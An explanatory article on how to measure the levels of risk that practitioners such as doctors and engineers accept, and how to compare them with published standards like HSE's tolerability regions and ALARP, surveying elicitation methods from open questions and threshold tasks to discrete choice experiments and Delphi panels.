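# Measuring the risk levels practitioners accept and comparing them with published safety standards

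## What a risk tolerance is, and how it can differ from a written standard

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person accepts in a stated situation. Doctors who decide whom to send home from an emergency department, engineers who sign off a bridge and developers who release an AI model all have one, whether or not they have ever put a number on it. Many of these fields also have a published threshold, which is a limit written down in a guideline, a building code, a law or a company's safety framework. Dividing one by the other gives a valid comparison only if both numbers describe the same harm, to the same people, over the same period.

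Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define it this way in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does much the same in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, separates risk from hazard in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A hazard is the potential for harm in a thing, such as a tank of flammable liquid. The risk is the chance that the tank hurts someone in a particular way.

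The period over which a risk is measured matters as much as the harm. For a person exposed for 2,000 hours a year, a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour amounts to about a 1 in 500 chance per year.

### Estimate, tolerance and rule

Two sober friends leave a party late on a Saturday night. Both put the chance of a serious crash on the drive home at about 1 in 100,000. One drives home, and the other sleeps on the sofa and leaves in the morning, when the drunk drivers are off the road. They agree about the danger but differ in how much of it they will accept. The first friend's tolerance for this trip is at least 1 in 100,000, and the second friend's is lower. Traffic law allows both of them to drive.

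The shared figure of 1 in 100,000 is a risk estimate, a belief that crash statistics can show to be wrong. A tolerance is closer to a preference, so statistics can't refute it. The rule is a text that anyone can look up. A researcher studying doctors could ask about all three with similar questions. "How likely is a patient like this to have a heart attack within a month?" yields an estimate. "What is the highest chance at which you would still send the patient home?" yields a tolerance. "What chance does your guideline allow?" yields only the doctor's belief about the rule, so the researcher still has to read the guideline.

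A person's behavior depends on both their estimate of the risk and their tolerance for it. Suppose a third friend would accept a risk of 1 in 50,000 but wrongly believes the drive carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, so she takes the other sofa. To an observer she looks just like the cautious friend, though her tolerance is higher than his. If they both saw the real crash figures, she would drive home and he would still stay.

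A person who estimates a risk at *p* and tolerates risks up to *t* goes ahead when *p* ≤ *t*. If the published threshold is *L*, the gap between the person's tolerance and the standard is the ratio *t*/*L*. A doctor who accepts a 2% chance of missing a heart attack, where a guideline allows 1%, has a gap of 2. The ratio does not depend on *p*, so a survey that collects only risk estimates cannot measure the gap. Surveys of emergency physicians about chest pain collect *t* directly.

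Published work uses several names for written thresholds. Koessler and colleagues list "risk limits", "tolerability limits" and "risk appetite", among others, and the US standards institute NIST uses "risk tolerances". A "risk tolerance" in a company document may therefore give no information about how much risk the company's engineers would accept.

A person's risk tolerance also varies from one decision to another. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, pointed out that people choose between courses of action and take the risks that come with them. The same driver may overtake a slow car because the time saved is worth the risk, and on another night delay the trip home until well after the bars close because waiting is little trouble. Both choices are sensible, but no single level of acceptable risk describes them both. After reviewing the risks Americans face and the standards that various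 bodies had set, the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly concluded that no fixed level of risk was acceptable in all cases.

A risk tolerance also depends on who bears the risk. Fischhoff compares a middle-aged worker who chooses to live by the factory gate, for the cheap housing and short commute, with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory opened next door. A rule that caps the risk at the same probability for both treats them alike, though only the worker chose the risk and benefits from it. A tolerance is therefore always relative to a benefit, an alternative and an exposed group, and if a question leaves these out, respondents may each assume different ones.

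### Reading tolerances from behaviour, or asking

Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, describe two ways to find out what risks a society accepts: survey people, or analyse recorded statistics on what they already do. A tolerance is called stated if it comes from people's answers and revealed if it is inferred from their conduct.

The best-known early attempt to infer accepted risk from accident records is a 1969 article in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies, so its accident records should reflect the risk it accepts. He expressed risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars, and plotted one against the other for activities such as motoring, flying and hunting. He concluded that the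 risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so when the benefit doubles, the accepted risk rises about eightfold. He also concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them.

Otway and Cohen re-examined whether these numbers, which came from accident statistics, were valid. The more serious problem is the assumption that people accept the risks they take. Behaviour reveals a tolerance only where people know the risk and have a real alternative. A driver who bought a car before manufacturers fitted seat belts had not weighed the extra danger and accepted it, because there were no cars with seat belts to buy.

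In a 1978 study, psychologists including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people directly what levels of risk they found acceptable. The participants, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also judged how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable. They thought most current risks were too high. This counts against Starr's premise, at least for this small, civic-minded sample, because people were living with risks they did not find acceptable. But the levels they called acceptable did rise with the benefit, which is consistent with part of Starr's finding.

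Asking people what risk they accept also has a weakness, because they may not have a settled answer before they are asked. Fischhoff later argued that informed judgments about trade-offs between risk and benefit require intensive interviews, in which respondents come to understand the risk, the benefit and their own attitude to both. Few surveys of busy professionals include interviews like these.

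### The usual shape of a written standard

Many safety regulators use two risk thresholds with a zone between them. The British version grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988 and extended the scheme to all workplace hazards in 2001.

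The unacceptable region is above the upper line. HSE rules out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. The broadly acceptable region is below the lower line, where risks are about as small as those people ignore in daily life and inspectors do not usually press for further reductions. The tolerable region is between the two lines. People tolerate these risks in return for a benefit, provided that someone has assessed them properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). "Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". HSE means that society as a whole will live with the risk, and does not claim that every individual would agree to it.

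For the risk of death to one person, HSE gives these guideline figures:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

The tolerable region for workers therefore spans a factor of a thousand, and the gap between a practitioner's tolerance and the standard depends heavily on which boundary the researcher picks. A site manager who accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 for the crew is 50 times stricter than the upper boundary but 20 times laxer than the lower one. The upper boundary also rarely constrains practice. HSE set it with the activities hardest to control in mind, and the actual death rate in construction in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

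The level of risk people tolerate also depends on the alternatives available. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a limit ten times stricter than the one for the general public. The limit can be stricter because refusing permission for new houses costs less than altering places that already exist.

ALARP is a legal duty with no numerical limit. Under a 1949 court ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble the next one would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR treats this mainly as a matter of reasoned argument, but it can be written as an inequality. If a measure costs *C*, the harm it averts has an expected value of *B*, and *k* is the factor at which disproportion becomes gross, the employer may decline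 the measure only when *C* > *k* × *B*. The law does not fix *k*. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is higher.

Suppose a machine guard would avert harm worth £20,000. With *k* at 3, the firm has to buy it at any price up to £60,000. A manager who refuses to buy it for £40,000 has breached the duty, even if every worker on the site faces a risk far below 1 in 1,000. ONR stresses that the duty and the regions are separate, so a risk can be broadly acceptable before anyone has reduced it to ALARP, and can remain unacceptable after the employer has done everything practicable. A gap calculated from probabilities therefore measures departure from only the numerical part of such a standard.

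Some standards, including most of HSE's exposure limits for hazardous substances, contain no probability of harm. Vrouwenvelder notes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that most structural codes do not deal directly with accepting risk. Code writers classify the consequences of a failure, choose a minimum reliability for each class and convert it into safety factors for the designer. An engineer can therefore apply the code for years without seeing the failure probability behind it.

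Written standards also change, so a comparison should give the date of the standard it uses. In June 2025, HSE (2025) was republishing its framework as web pages and did not intend to change the principles. That November, a taskforce set up by the British government proposed in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that ministers redefine tolerability for nuclear work and replace "gross disproportion" with plain proportionality. The prime minister accepted all the recommendations in principle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025). The Treasury expects completion by the end of 2027, according to its statement in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

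American nuclear rules have a similar structure. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) describes maximum doses combined with a continuing duty to reduce exposure further. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop that duty and keep the dose limits. The commission considers that the duty left operators unsure how far below the limit was far enough, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

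### Why measure informal tolerances

One reason to measure risk tolerance is to predict whether people will follow a standard. If workers accept far more risk than the limit allows, breaches are likely when nobody is checking. If they accept far less, tightening the limit may change nothing. HSE found something like the second case with asbestos. In May 2026 it announced in *Asbestos control limit review published* that the legal limit would stay at 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air. Most asbestos work already aims at exposures well below that, and HSE found that training, competence, site discipline and enforcement influence exposure more than the limit does. Exposures stay that low only when crews follow the requirements, and the limit is not evidence that they do.

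Regulators also base new rules on existing tolerances. HSE regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based that limit on the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Because the limit came from a revealed tolerance, a risk the country was already living with, a later study finding that chemical companies' behaviour matched it would prove little.

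The third use is to detect drift, where practice moves away from a rule while its text stays the same. Practice can drift towards strictness, as the British nuclear taskforce described. ONR publishes a "basic safety objective" for each of nine measures of risk, a level below which its inspectors need not press for further improvements. According to the taskforce, companies and regulators have come to treat such objectives as targets they must meet. The objective for radiation reaching a member of the public in normal operation is 0.02 millisieverts a year. It is derived from HSE's lower line, a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, using standard radiation models that put the added risk of death at 5% per sievert (the unit of dose). The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures.

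In 2006 the regulator lowered some of its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. Its estimates of the risk had hardly changed, and no new evidence of harm had prompted either the lower doses or the lower targets.

The taskforce was asked to examine cost and delay, and it relied on case studies and testimony, so its account is good evidence that drift happened but a poor guide to how much. It also doesn't establish whose tolerance fell, or whether anyone's did. The taskforce found that companies often add safety measures they consider unnecessary, because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort than adding the measure. An analyst who inferred risk tolerance from those designs would conclude that the engineers accept almost no risk, when many of them may have just wanted their approval on time.

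## Methods of asking practitioners how much risk they accept

To measure stated risk tolerance, a researcher can ask practitioners for a number, or offer them choices and calculate the number from their answers. Asking directly takes a minute, but it works only if the respondent has a number to give. Choices take longer but are more like the decisions practitioners make at work. *Eliciting public preferences for healthcare* (Ryan, Scott and colleagues, 2001) classifies ranking, rating and choice tasks as quantitative methods, and interviews and Delphi panels as qualitative ones.

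One case can illustrate most of the methods. A patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the first tests are normal. The doctor can send the patient home or keep them overnight for observation. The harm is a major adverse cardiac event (MACE), such as a heart attack or cardiac death, within 30 days. With any method, respondents need to know the patient's situation, the options, the harm and the time period before they answer.

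### Open questions and lists of levels

The shortest method is to ask an open numerical question, such as "What is the highest chance of a major adverse cardiac event (MACE) within 30 days at which you would still send this patient home?" The doctor writes a percentage or a frequency such as 1 in 200, which the researcher can compare directly with the guideline's figure.

Few doctors have a maximum acceptable risk in mind, so many will answer an open question with a round figure. A zero may mean "I accept no risk" or "I object to the question", and a separate box for each would distinguish them. Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, used an open question only for people who had already accepted the highest risk on offer. They caution that open answers may give a different threshold from a series of fixed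 choices. Open questions suit people who handle probabilities every day, such as reliability engineers, and pilot studies that need to find out what range of answers to expect.

Researchers can give respondents a list of risk levels, such as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and ask them to tick the highest they would accept. Respondents then don't have to come up with a number themselves. Each answer gives a range for the respondent's tolerance. A doctor who ticks 1% would accept a 1% risk but not a 2% risk, so her limit is at least 1% but below 2%. The levels on the list also influence the answers, so researchers should report the whole list with the results.

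Corica, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Intraoperative radiotherapy for early breast cancer*, mailed a questionnaire of this kind to health professionals in Western Australia in 2004 and again in 2011. It compared conventional radiotherapy after breast surgery, which takes up to seven weeks of daily visits, with a newer single-dose treatment. In the scenario, conventional radiotherapy left a 6% risk that the cancer would return in the breast, while the risk with the single dose rose from 6% in steps of one percentage point. Respondents marked the highest risk they would accept to avoid the weeks of visits. They were told that a recurrence would not affect survival.

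| Highest extra risk accepted for the single dose | 2004 (80 people) | 2011 (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would not have it at any risk | 7.5% | 3% |
| None (equal risk only) | 18% | 21% |
| 1 to 3 points | 56% | 59% |
| 4 points or more | 19% | 17% |

The median respondent finished the questionnaire in eight or nine minutes, and no more than 15% found the questions hard to answer. Only 45% of recipients responded in 2004 and 35% in 2011, and the researchers could not follow up with nonrespondents because the forms were anonymous. The list stopped at 5 extra points in 2004 and 6 in 2011, so anyone who accepted the last step might have accepted more.

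A bigger obstacle to comparing these answers with a guideline is that the questionnaire asked professionals what they would accept if they were the patient, while a guideline governs what they do to other people. A nurse who would accept an extra 3 points for herself may not think it right to recommend that to a patient. Also, only about a quarter of the respondents were doctors. A study of professional tolerance has to specify who bears the risk and ask the people who make the decision.

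### The ratio method

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs used no probabilities in their 1978 study of League of Women Voters members. Participants sorted the 30 activities into those whose present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. They then stated how many times safer the activities in the first group should be and how many times riskier those in the last group could be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one that was good enough, where further safety was not worth what it would take to achieve.

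The practitioner's answer is recorded as a risk adjustment factor, which is 5 for "five times safer", 1 for "acceptable", and 1/2 for "twice as risky would be fine". Dividing the present risk by this factor gives the acceptable risk.

About 50% of the 1978 judgments were that an activity was too risky, 40% that it was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, keeping the wording as close as they could. Only 26% of the 2013 judgments were "too risky", while 66% were "acceptable" and 8% "could be riskier". Acceptable risk had correlated modestly with perceived benefit in 1978 (0.42 and 0.31 in the two halves of the sample), but this link was gone in 2013. That weakens the original study's support for Starr.

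Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that standards may have changed since 1978, or that many of the activities really had become safer, which they think more likely. The ratio method can't separate these explanations, because every answer is relative to what the respondent believes the present risk is. Suppose an engineer says that a type of valve should be five times safer. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, the researcher will record a tolerance of 1 in 50,000. But if the engineer believes the rate is 1 in 1,000, the tolerance she has in mind is 1 in 5,000, and the recorded figure is wrong by a factor of ten. Researchers can avoid this error by stating the present rate in the question, or by asking for the engineer's estimate and calculating the tolerance from it.

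Averages of these factors can also hide disagreement. Both studies used geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large answers. But if one person wants an activity to be ten times safer and another would allow it to be ten times riskier, their average is exactly 1, or "acceptable". Handguns, which the 2013 sample rated the riskiest item, had average factors of 1.0 and 1.1. Respondents could have found the current risk acceptable, or opposing answers could have cancelled out, and the distribution of answers would be needed to distinguish the two.

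The task is also tiring. Participants in both studies read a warning that it was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and after a pilot Fox-Glassman and Weber split the 30 items into blocks of six. For practitioners, the method works best with a few familiar systems whose failure rates everyone knows. With such systems, an engineer may find it more natural to say whether a system should be safer, and by how much, than to give a probability to seven decimal places.

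### The threshold technique

In the threshold technique, the researcher repeatedly offers the respondent a choice, changing one risk each time, until the respondent switches. *Using the Threshold Technique to Elicit Patient Preferences* (Hauber and Coulter, 2019) describes the procedure and reviews 43 medical studies that used it, in which it went by half a dozen names.

1. Describe a reference option, usually current practice, and a target option that offers a benefit at some extra risk.
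2. Ask which the respondent would choose.
3. If they choose the target, raise its risk. If they choose the reference, lower the target's risk.
4. Repeat until the highest accepted risk and the lowest refused risk are close enough together for the purpose of the study.

In the chest pain case, overnight observation is the reference and going home is the target. A clinician might answer like this:

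| Risk of a MACE if sent home | Clinician's choice | Where the tolerance must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send home | 1% or above |
| 4% | Keep in | Between 1% and 4% |
| 2% | Send home | Between 2% and 4% |
| 3% | Keep in | Between 2% and 3% |

After four questions, the clinician's tolerance is known to be between 2% and 3%, which is two to three times the risk allowed by a 1% guideline. If the guideline allowed 2.5%, the same answers would not show whether the clinician's tolerance was above or below it, so it is sensible to include the published threshold among the risk levels asked about.

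To average the results, an analyst can treat each person's tolerance as the midpoint of their interval, here 2.5%. Interval regression is better because it estimates the mean and spread of tolerances that best explain all the intervals, and it can include people who accepted every risk offered and whose intervals therefore have no upper limit.

Researchers can also reverse these steps, fixing the risk and shrinking the benefit until the respondent no longer accepts the risk. This gives a minimum acceptable benefit, which 28 of the 43 studies measured. Devereaux and colleagues, whose 2001 study is Hauber and Coulter's main example, used both methods with patients and physicians. They asked about warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause severe bleeding. To cut the two-year risk of stroke by 8 percentage points, physicians would accept on average 10.3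 extra points of bleeding risk, and patients 17.4. With the extra bleeding risk fixed at 2 points, physicians wanted the risk of stroke to fall by at least 2.5 points, and patients by 1.8. Physicians were more cautious on both measures, though those who treated more patients with an irregular heartbeat accepted more bleeding.

The physicians required 1.25 points of stroke prevention for each point of bleeding in one answer, but only about 0.8 in the other. The burdens of warfarin could explain the difference, since even a small benefit must first outweigh the blood tests, hospital visits and expense. The two answers would be consistent if physicians considered these burdens equivalent to about 1.2 points of stroke risk. Alternatively, the starting figures may have influenced the answers, since the bleeding exercise began at a risk of 25%. To test these explanations, researchers should measure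 the bleeding risk physicians tolerate at two or more levels of benefit and vary the starting point at random.

Repeat interviews give mixed evidence on how stable the thresholds are. In Kennedy and colleagues' study of Crohn's disease, answers given two to four weeks apart differed on average by less than 5% of the largest possible change. Brundage and colleagues re-interviewed respondents in a lung cancer study after about six weeks and found that 85% of the thresholds had fallen. Random variation would have raised about half of them, so the change was systematic, perhaps because the first interview had prompted people to think more about the question.

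The technique gives a result for each person and needs no elaborate design. According to Veldwijk and colleagues, typical studies have fewer than 100 respondents. That makes it practical for a single hospital department or engineering firm. However, each risk requires a separate series of questions, so the method becomes tedious with more than two or three risks.

### The standard gamble

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how bad a condition is. The respondent chooses between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that either cures it or kills. The interviewer varies the chance of death until the respondent can't decide. If a cardiologist can't decide when the treatment carries a 5% risk of death, that is the highest risk she accepts for a cure. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, the condition has a value of 0.95.

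The standard gamble and the threshold technique are closely related, and early threshold studies were described as modified standard gambles. In the gamble, one option is certain and the other can end in the best or the worst outcome, and the resulting values can be compared across conditions. The threshold technique allows uncertainty in both options, as in most real decisions. For example, the chest pain patient still faces some risk if the doctor keeps them overnight. The gamble is therefore the better choice when a study needs health values for a cost-effectiveness model or a decision analysis, and when the harm being studied is death or something similar. It usually needs an interviewer to explain the idea of risking one's life at a given probability.

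Some studies use gambles for money to measure risk aversion. *Therapeutic decisions under uncertainty for spinal muscular atrophy*, a study protocol, describes a task in which physicians name the smallest guaranteed sum they would accept instead of an even chance of €400 or nothing. The risk aversion score is the gamble's average value, €200, minus the sum named, so a physician who says €150 scores 50. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* describes a similar exercise with 338 staff, patients and carers in Britain. They made series of seven choices between, for example, a guaranteed £70 and a chance of £20 or £160, and some series used healthy days instead of money. Scores like these may help explain why one doctor admits more patients than another, but they can't be compared numerically with a guideline's limit because they don't include a probability of medical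 harm.

### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that each combine several features, and the researcher infers from their choices how much each feature matters. A doctor might compare two discharge policies that differ in the risk of a major adverse cardiac event (MACE), the hours a patient spends in the department and the cost. All three values change in the next question. Respondents don't have to state a tolerance, and the trade-off being studied isn't obvious from any one question.

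The researcher first picks the features and their possible levels, usually from the literature and interviews. Software then selects packages whose differences reveal the most about the weights. Veldwijk and colleagues asked members of the British public about drugs to prevent rheumatoid arthritis, using six features and 60 choices, of which each person answered 15.

The analysis gives every package a utility, a score for how attractive it is, by adding up the weights of its features. In the common logit model the probability of choosing package A over package B is

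P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

where V_A and V_B are the two utilities. Equal utilities mean an even split.

Suppose a policy offers a benefit worth 1.2 utility units, and each extra percentage point of risk costs 0.3 units. The maximum acceptable risk is the increase in risk that exactly uses up the benefit:

1.2 / 0.3 = 4 percentage points.

With 2 extra points of risk, the policy still scores 0.6 units higher than the alternative, and the model predicts that about 65% of choices will go to it. That predicted share falls to 50% at 4 points and about 35% at 6. The 4-point figure is therefore a balance point for the group, and many respondents will have a personal limit well above or below it.

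A practitioner's answer of 4 percentage points is also an increase over the risk of the existing policy. If that policy already carries a 1% risk, the practitioner tolerates 5% in total. Against a guideline limit of 2%, the gap is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. Someone who forgot the baseline would divide 4 by 2 and report a gap of 2.

The simple division assumes that each point of risk causes the same loss. If the loss were 0.3 units per point for the first 3 points and 0.6 per point after that, the total loss would equal the benefit at 3.5 points. *Patient Benefit-Risk Tradeoffs for Radioactive Iodine-Refractory Differentiated Thyroid Cancer Treatments* allows the loss per point to vary in this way by adding squared terms to the model for severe hypertension, one of the side effects it studied.

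Options with several risks raise another difficulty, because the usual calculation increases one risk while holding the others constant. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) point out in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that patients have to take all of a treatment's risks together, and their method finds the combinations that people would accept. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* studied people with the blood cancer multiple myeloma. For two more years without relapse, those willing to trade would accept either a 30% risk of hospitalisation, provided the treatment itself carried no risk of death, or up to an 8% risk of death. A treatment with both risks at those levels would far exceed what they had agreed to, although someone reading a table of the two limits might think they would accept it.

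Choice experiments work with practitioners as well as patients. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports one with 164 physicians and 152 patients, which found that the two groups weighed strokes and bleeding differently. A standard choice experiment has 100 to 300 respondents, and that many practitioners can be hard to find. A country may have fewer than 100 people who sign off on dams, for example. The method is worth the extra resources when practitioners consider risk together with several other factors and the study needs to measure how much weight they give each one.

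### Interviews about a real case

Questionnaires use invented cases, but an interviewer can start from a decision that the practitioner actually made. Hard decisions are best, because a decision feels hard when the estimated risk is close to the person's tolerance. The interviewer can therefore learn more about that tolerance from one hard decision than from a dozen easy ones. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a well-known procedure of this type, the critical decision method, in interviews with fire commanders.

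The interviewer asks for a recent case in which the practitioner seriously considered doing the opposite of what they did. Together they go through the case in order, establishing what the practitioner knew and what the options were at each point. The interviewer then asks for a risk estimate. For example, they might ask a doctor, "Before you sent her home, what did you think the chance of a heart attack was?" If the doctor says 1 in 200, the interviewer changes only the risk, asking whether the doctor would have sent her home at 1 in 100, then at 1 in 50, and so on. The doctor might hesitate at 1 in 50 and refuse at 1 in 30. This step is a threshold task built around a real patient. The interviewer then returns the risk to 1 in 200 and changes other facts, asking what the doctor would have done if the patient had lived alone or the ward had been empty.

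The answers to these last questions are often more informative than the number. A doctor who says she would have kept the patient in hospital if a bed had been free accepts a level of risk that depends on bed space, so it would be misleading to treat her figure as a fixed personal standard.

Two people then code the reasons. They first read a few transcripts and agree on a list of categories, such as fear of a complaint, the patient's wishes, lack of beds and the guideline itself. They code the remaining transcripts separately and report how far their agreement exceeded chance. Counting the interviews in which a reason appears is safer than counting every mention, because one talkative surgeon can dominate a count of mentions.

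The main weakness of interviews about past cases is that they rely on memory. A doctor whose patient later had a heart attack will find it hard to recall how small the risk looked beforehand. Asking for one case that ended well and one that ended badly at least shows whether the outcome affects the account. Each interview also takes perhaps an hour, plus several more for transcription and coding, and twenty interviews won't give a reliable average. Interviews suit the start of a project, when the researcher doesn't yet know what the practitioners are weighing, and the end, when a survey has revealed a gap that nobody can explain.

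Interviews can also test a questionnaire. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) asked 24 adults to explain their reasoning aloud during a choice experiment. They found clear evidence that participants traded one feature against another, as the method assumes. Fifteen such interviews, the number Veldwijk and colleagues held, can reveal a question that respondents understand differently from its author before the survey goes out.

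### Delphi panels

A Delphi panel asks a group of experts the same question several times and shows them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s to use a group's knowledge without letting the most senior person decide the answer.

In the first round, each panellist answers alone, giving a figure and reasons. The organiser sends everyone the median, the spread and the anonymised reasons. Panellists then answer again and may keep or change their figures. The organiser should decide beforehand when to stop, for example after three rounds or when the answers stop changing. Continuing until the panellists agree is a poor rule because it guarantees that the study will find agreement.

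In a hypothetical example, nine emergency physicians first answer the chest pain question with 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 5%. In the second round, they answer 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 2%. The median is 1% in both rounds, but the highest answer falls from fifty times the lowest to four times the lowest. A report of only the second round would omit the initial disagreement and make the profession appear to be in near agreement.

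The physicians may have converged because they learned something, such as a danger of overnight admission that one of them pointed out and the others had forgotten. They may also have converged because holding an outlying figure is uncomfortable, because the organiser asked only the outliers to justify themselves, or because those who would not change their figures dropped out. When a panel estimates next year's failure rate, later data can show whether the group moved towards the truth, but no data can show this for a tolerance. Agreement on a tolerance shows that the panel can live with a common figure, which is useful to a committee writing a guideline but much less useful for measuring what practitioners accept now.

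The first round therefore measures the risk that panel members accept, and any later round separately measures how discussion changes their answers. Organisers can also test for conformity by showing half the panel only the other members' reasons and the other half only their numbers. If the half that saw only numbers converges just as much, argument did not cause the convergence.

### When the same people answer by two methods

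Two methods that both measure risk tolerance should give roughly the same number for the same person. Veldwijk and colleagues tested this with 982 British adults, who did a choice experiment and a threshold task in random order. Participants imagined having a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. The table shows the average extra risk they would accept from a drug that reduced that chance by 40 percentage points.

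| Harm | Choice experiment | Threshold technique |
|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 50.8 points | 18.1 points |
| Serious infection | 14.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Serious side effects | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |

The infection figure follows from the published weights. Each point off the chance of arthritis was worth 0.05 units, so 40 points were worth 2 units. Each point of infection risk took away 0.14 units, so about 14 points (2 ÷ 0.14) would cancel that benefit.

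For the two serious harms, the confidence intervals from the two methods overlapped, which the researchers took as agreement. The intervals for infection barely overlapped, and in some alternative versions of the analysis they did not overlap at all. For mild side effects, the two methods gave very different results. The highest risk of mild side effects in the choice experiment was 10%, so its limit of 50.8 points comes from extending a straight line to about five times the range that participants had considered. The threshold task was also flawed because it started at 5%, which may have kept people's answers near that figure. Neither method's figure for mild side effects deserves much trust, and researchers should state prominently when a result falls outside the levels they offered.

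More people found the choice experiment easy to understand (72%, against 65% for the threshold task), despite its reputation for being harder. The threshold task was better at showing differences between groups. In its results, risk tolerance varied with health literacy, numeracy and family history, while the choice experiment showed no significant differences on any of these.

*Means Can Be Deceiving* (Sutphin, Wallace and Reed, 2026) compared the choice experiment and the threshold technique person by person. The 249 people surveyed considered devices for treating blocked leg arteries. Some devices meant fewer repeat procedures but a higher risk of death within five years. The average maximum acceptable risk was 13.0% by choice experiment and 13.8% by threshold technique. Yet the two results were more than 2 percentage points apart for 48% of individuals, and these differences largely cancelled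 out in the average.

These results therefore give some support for comparing a profession's average with a guideline, but not for claiming, for example, that 30% of surgeons exceed the limit, because that requires each surgeon's figure to be roughly right. Individual estimates are imprecise partly because a dozen or so choices provide little information about the person who made them. In the arthritis study, the tolerances for infection that Veldwijk and colleagues calculated from individual estimates averaged 20.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −28.9 to 70.1.

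Two methods can also give similar weights to a treatment's features but different maximum acceptable risks. *An Empirical Comparison of Discrete Choice Experiment and Best Worst Scaling* asked American men aged 45 to 65 about hip replacement, using a choice experiment and a task in which they picked the best and worst feature of a single operation. The weights were comparable, but the maximum acceptable risks differed, according to ISPOR's *Study finds best worst scaling comparable to discrete choice experiment* (2016), a press release from a health economics society. This may be partly because the maximum acceptable risk is calculated by dividing the weight of a benefit by the weight of each point of risk. If a point of risk has a weight of 0.3 units under one method and 0.2 under another, the weights look similar, but a benefit of 1.2 units offsets 4 points of risk under the first method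 and 6 under the second.

All three comparisons involved patients or the public. Clinicians and engineers know their risks better and may be more consistent, but that is a guess. Agreement between two questionnaires doesn't show that either predicts behaviour. In 2019, Hauber and Coulter listed whether the threshold technique does so as a question still to be studied, and in 2023 Veldwijk and colleagues could point only to "first insights" on the same question for choice experiments in healthcare.

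### Choosing a method

*Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, the protocol for a haemophilia study, shows a sensible way to choose a method. Its researchers judged nine methods against the study's needs, which included measuring trade-offs and differences between people, a small minimum sample, and a survey that respondents could complete unsupervised. In studies of practitioners, the number of people available will often determine the choice. The sample sizes below for the threshold technique and the choice experiment are the usual ones reported by Veldwijk and colleagues, and the other entries on burden are rough guides.

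| Method | What it yields | Burden | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open numerical question | One figure per person | About a minute | Respondents use probabilities at work, or a pilot has to find the range |
| List of levels | An interval per person | A few minutes, on paper or online | A large survey with one main harm and a known range of answers |
| Ratio method | A multiple of the present risk | Tiring beyond a few items | Everyone knows the present failure rate, and absolute probabilities are tiny |
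| Threshold technique | A narrow interval per person | Three or more questions per risk; usually under 100 people | Few practitioners are available, and differences between them matter |
| Standard gamble | Highest accepted risk of death for a cure, and a health value | Usually an interviewer | A decision analysis needs health values |
| Discrete choice experiment | Weights for each feature, and a group's maximum acceptable risk | 8 to 15 choices each; 100 to 300 people; specialist design and analysis | Risk competes with several other considerations |
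| Case interview | A switching point in a real case, with reasons | About an hour each, plus coding | The reasons are unknown, or a survey has found a gap nobody can explain |
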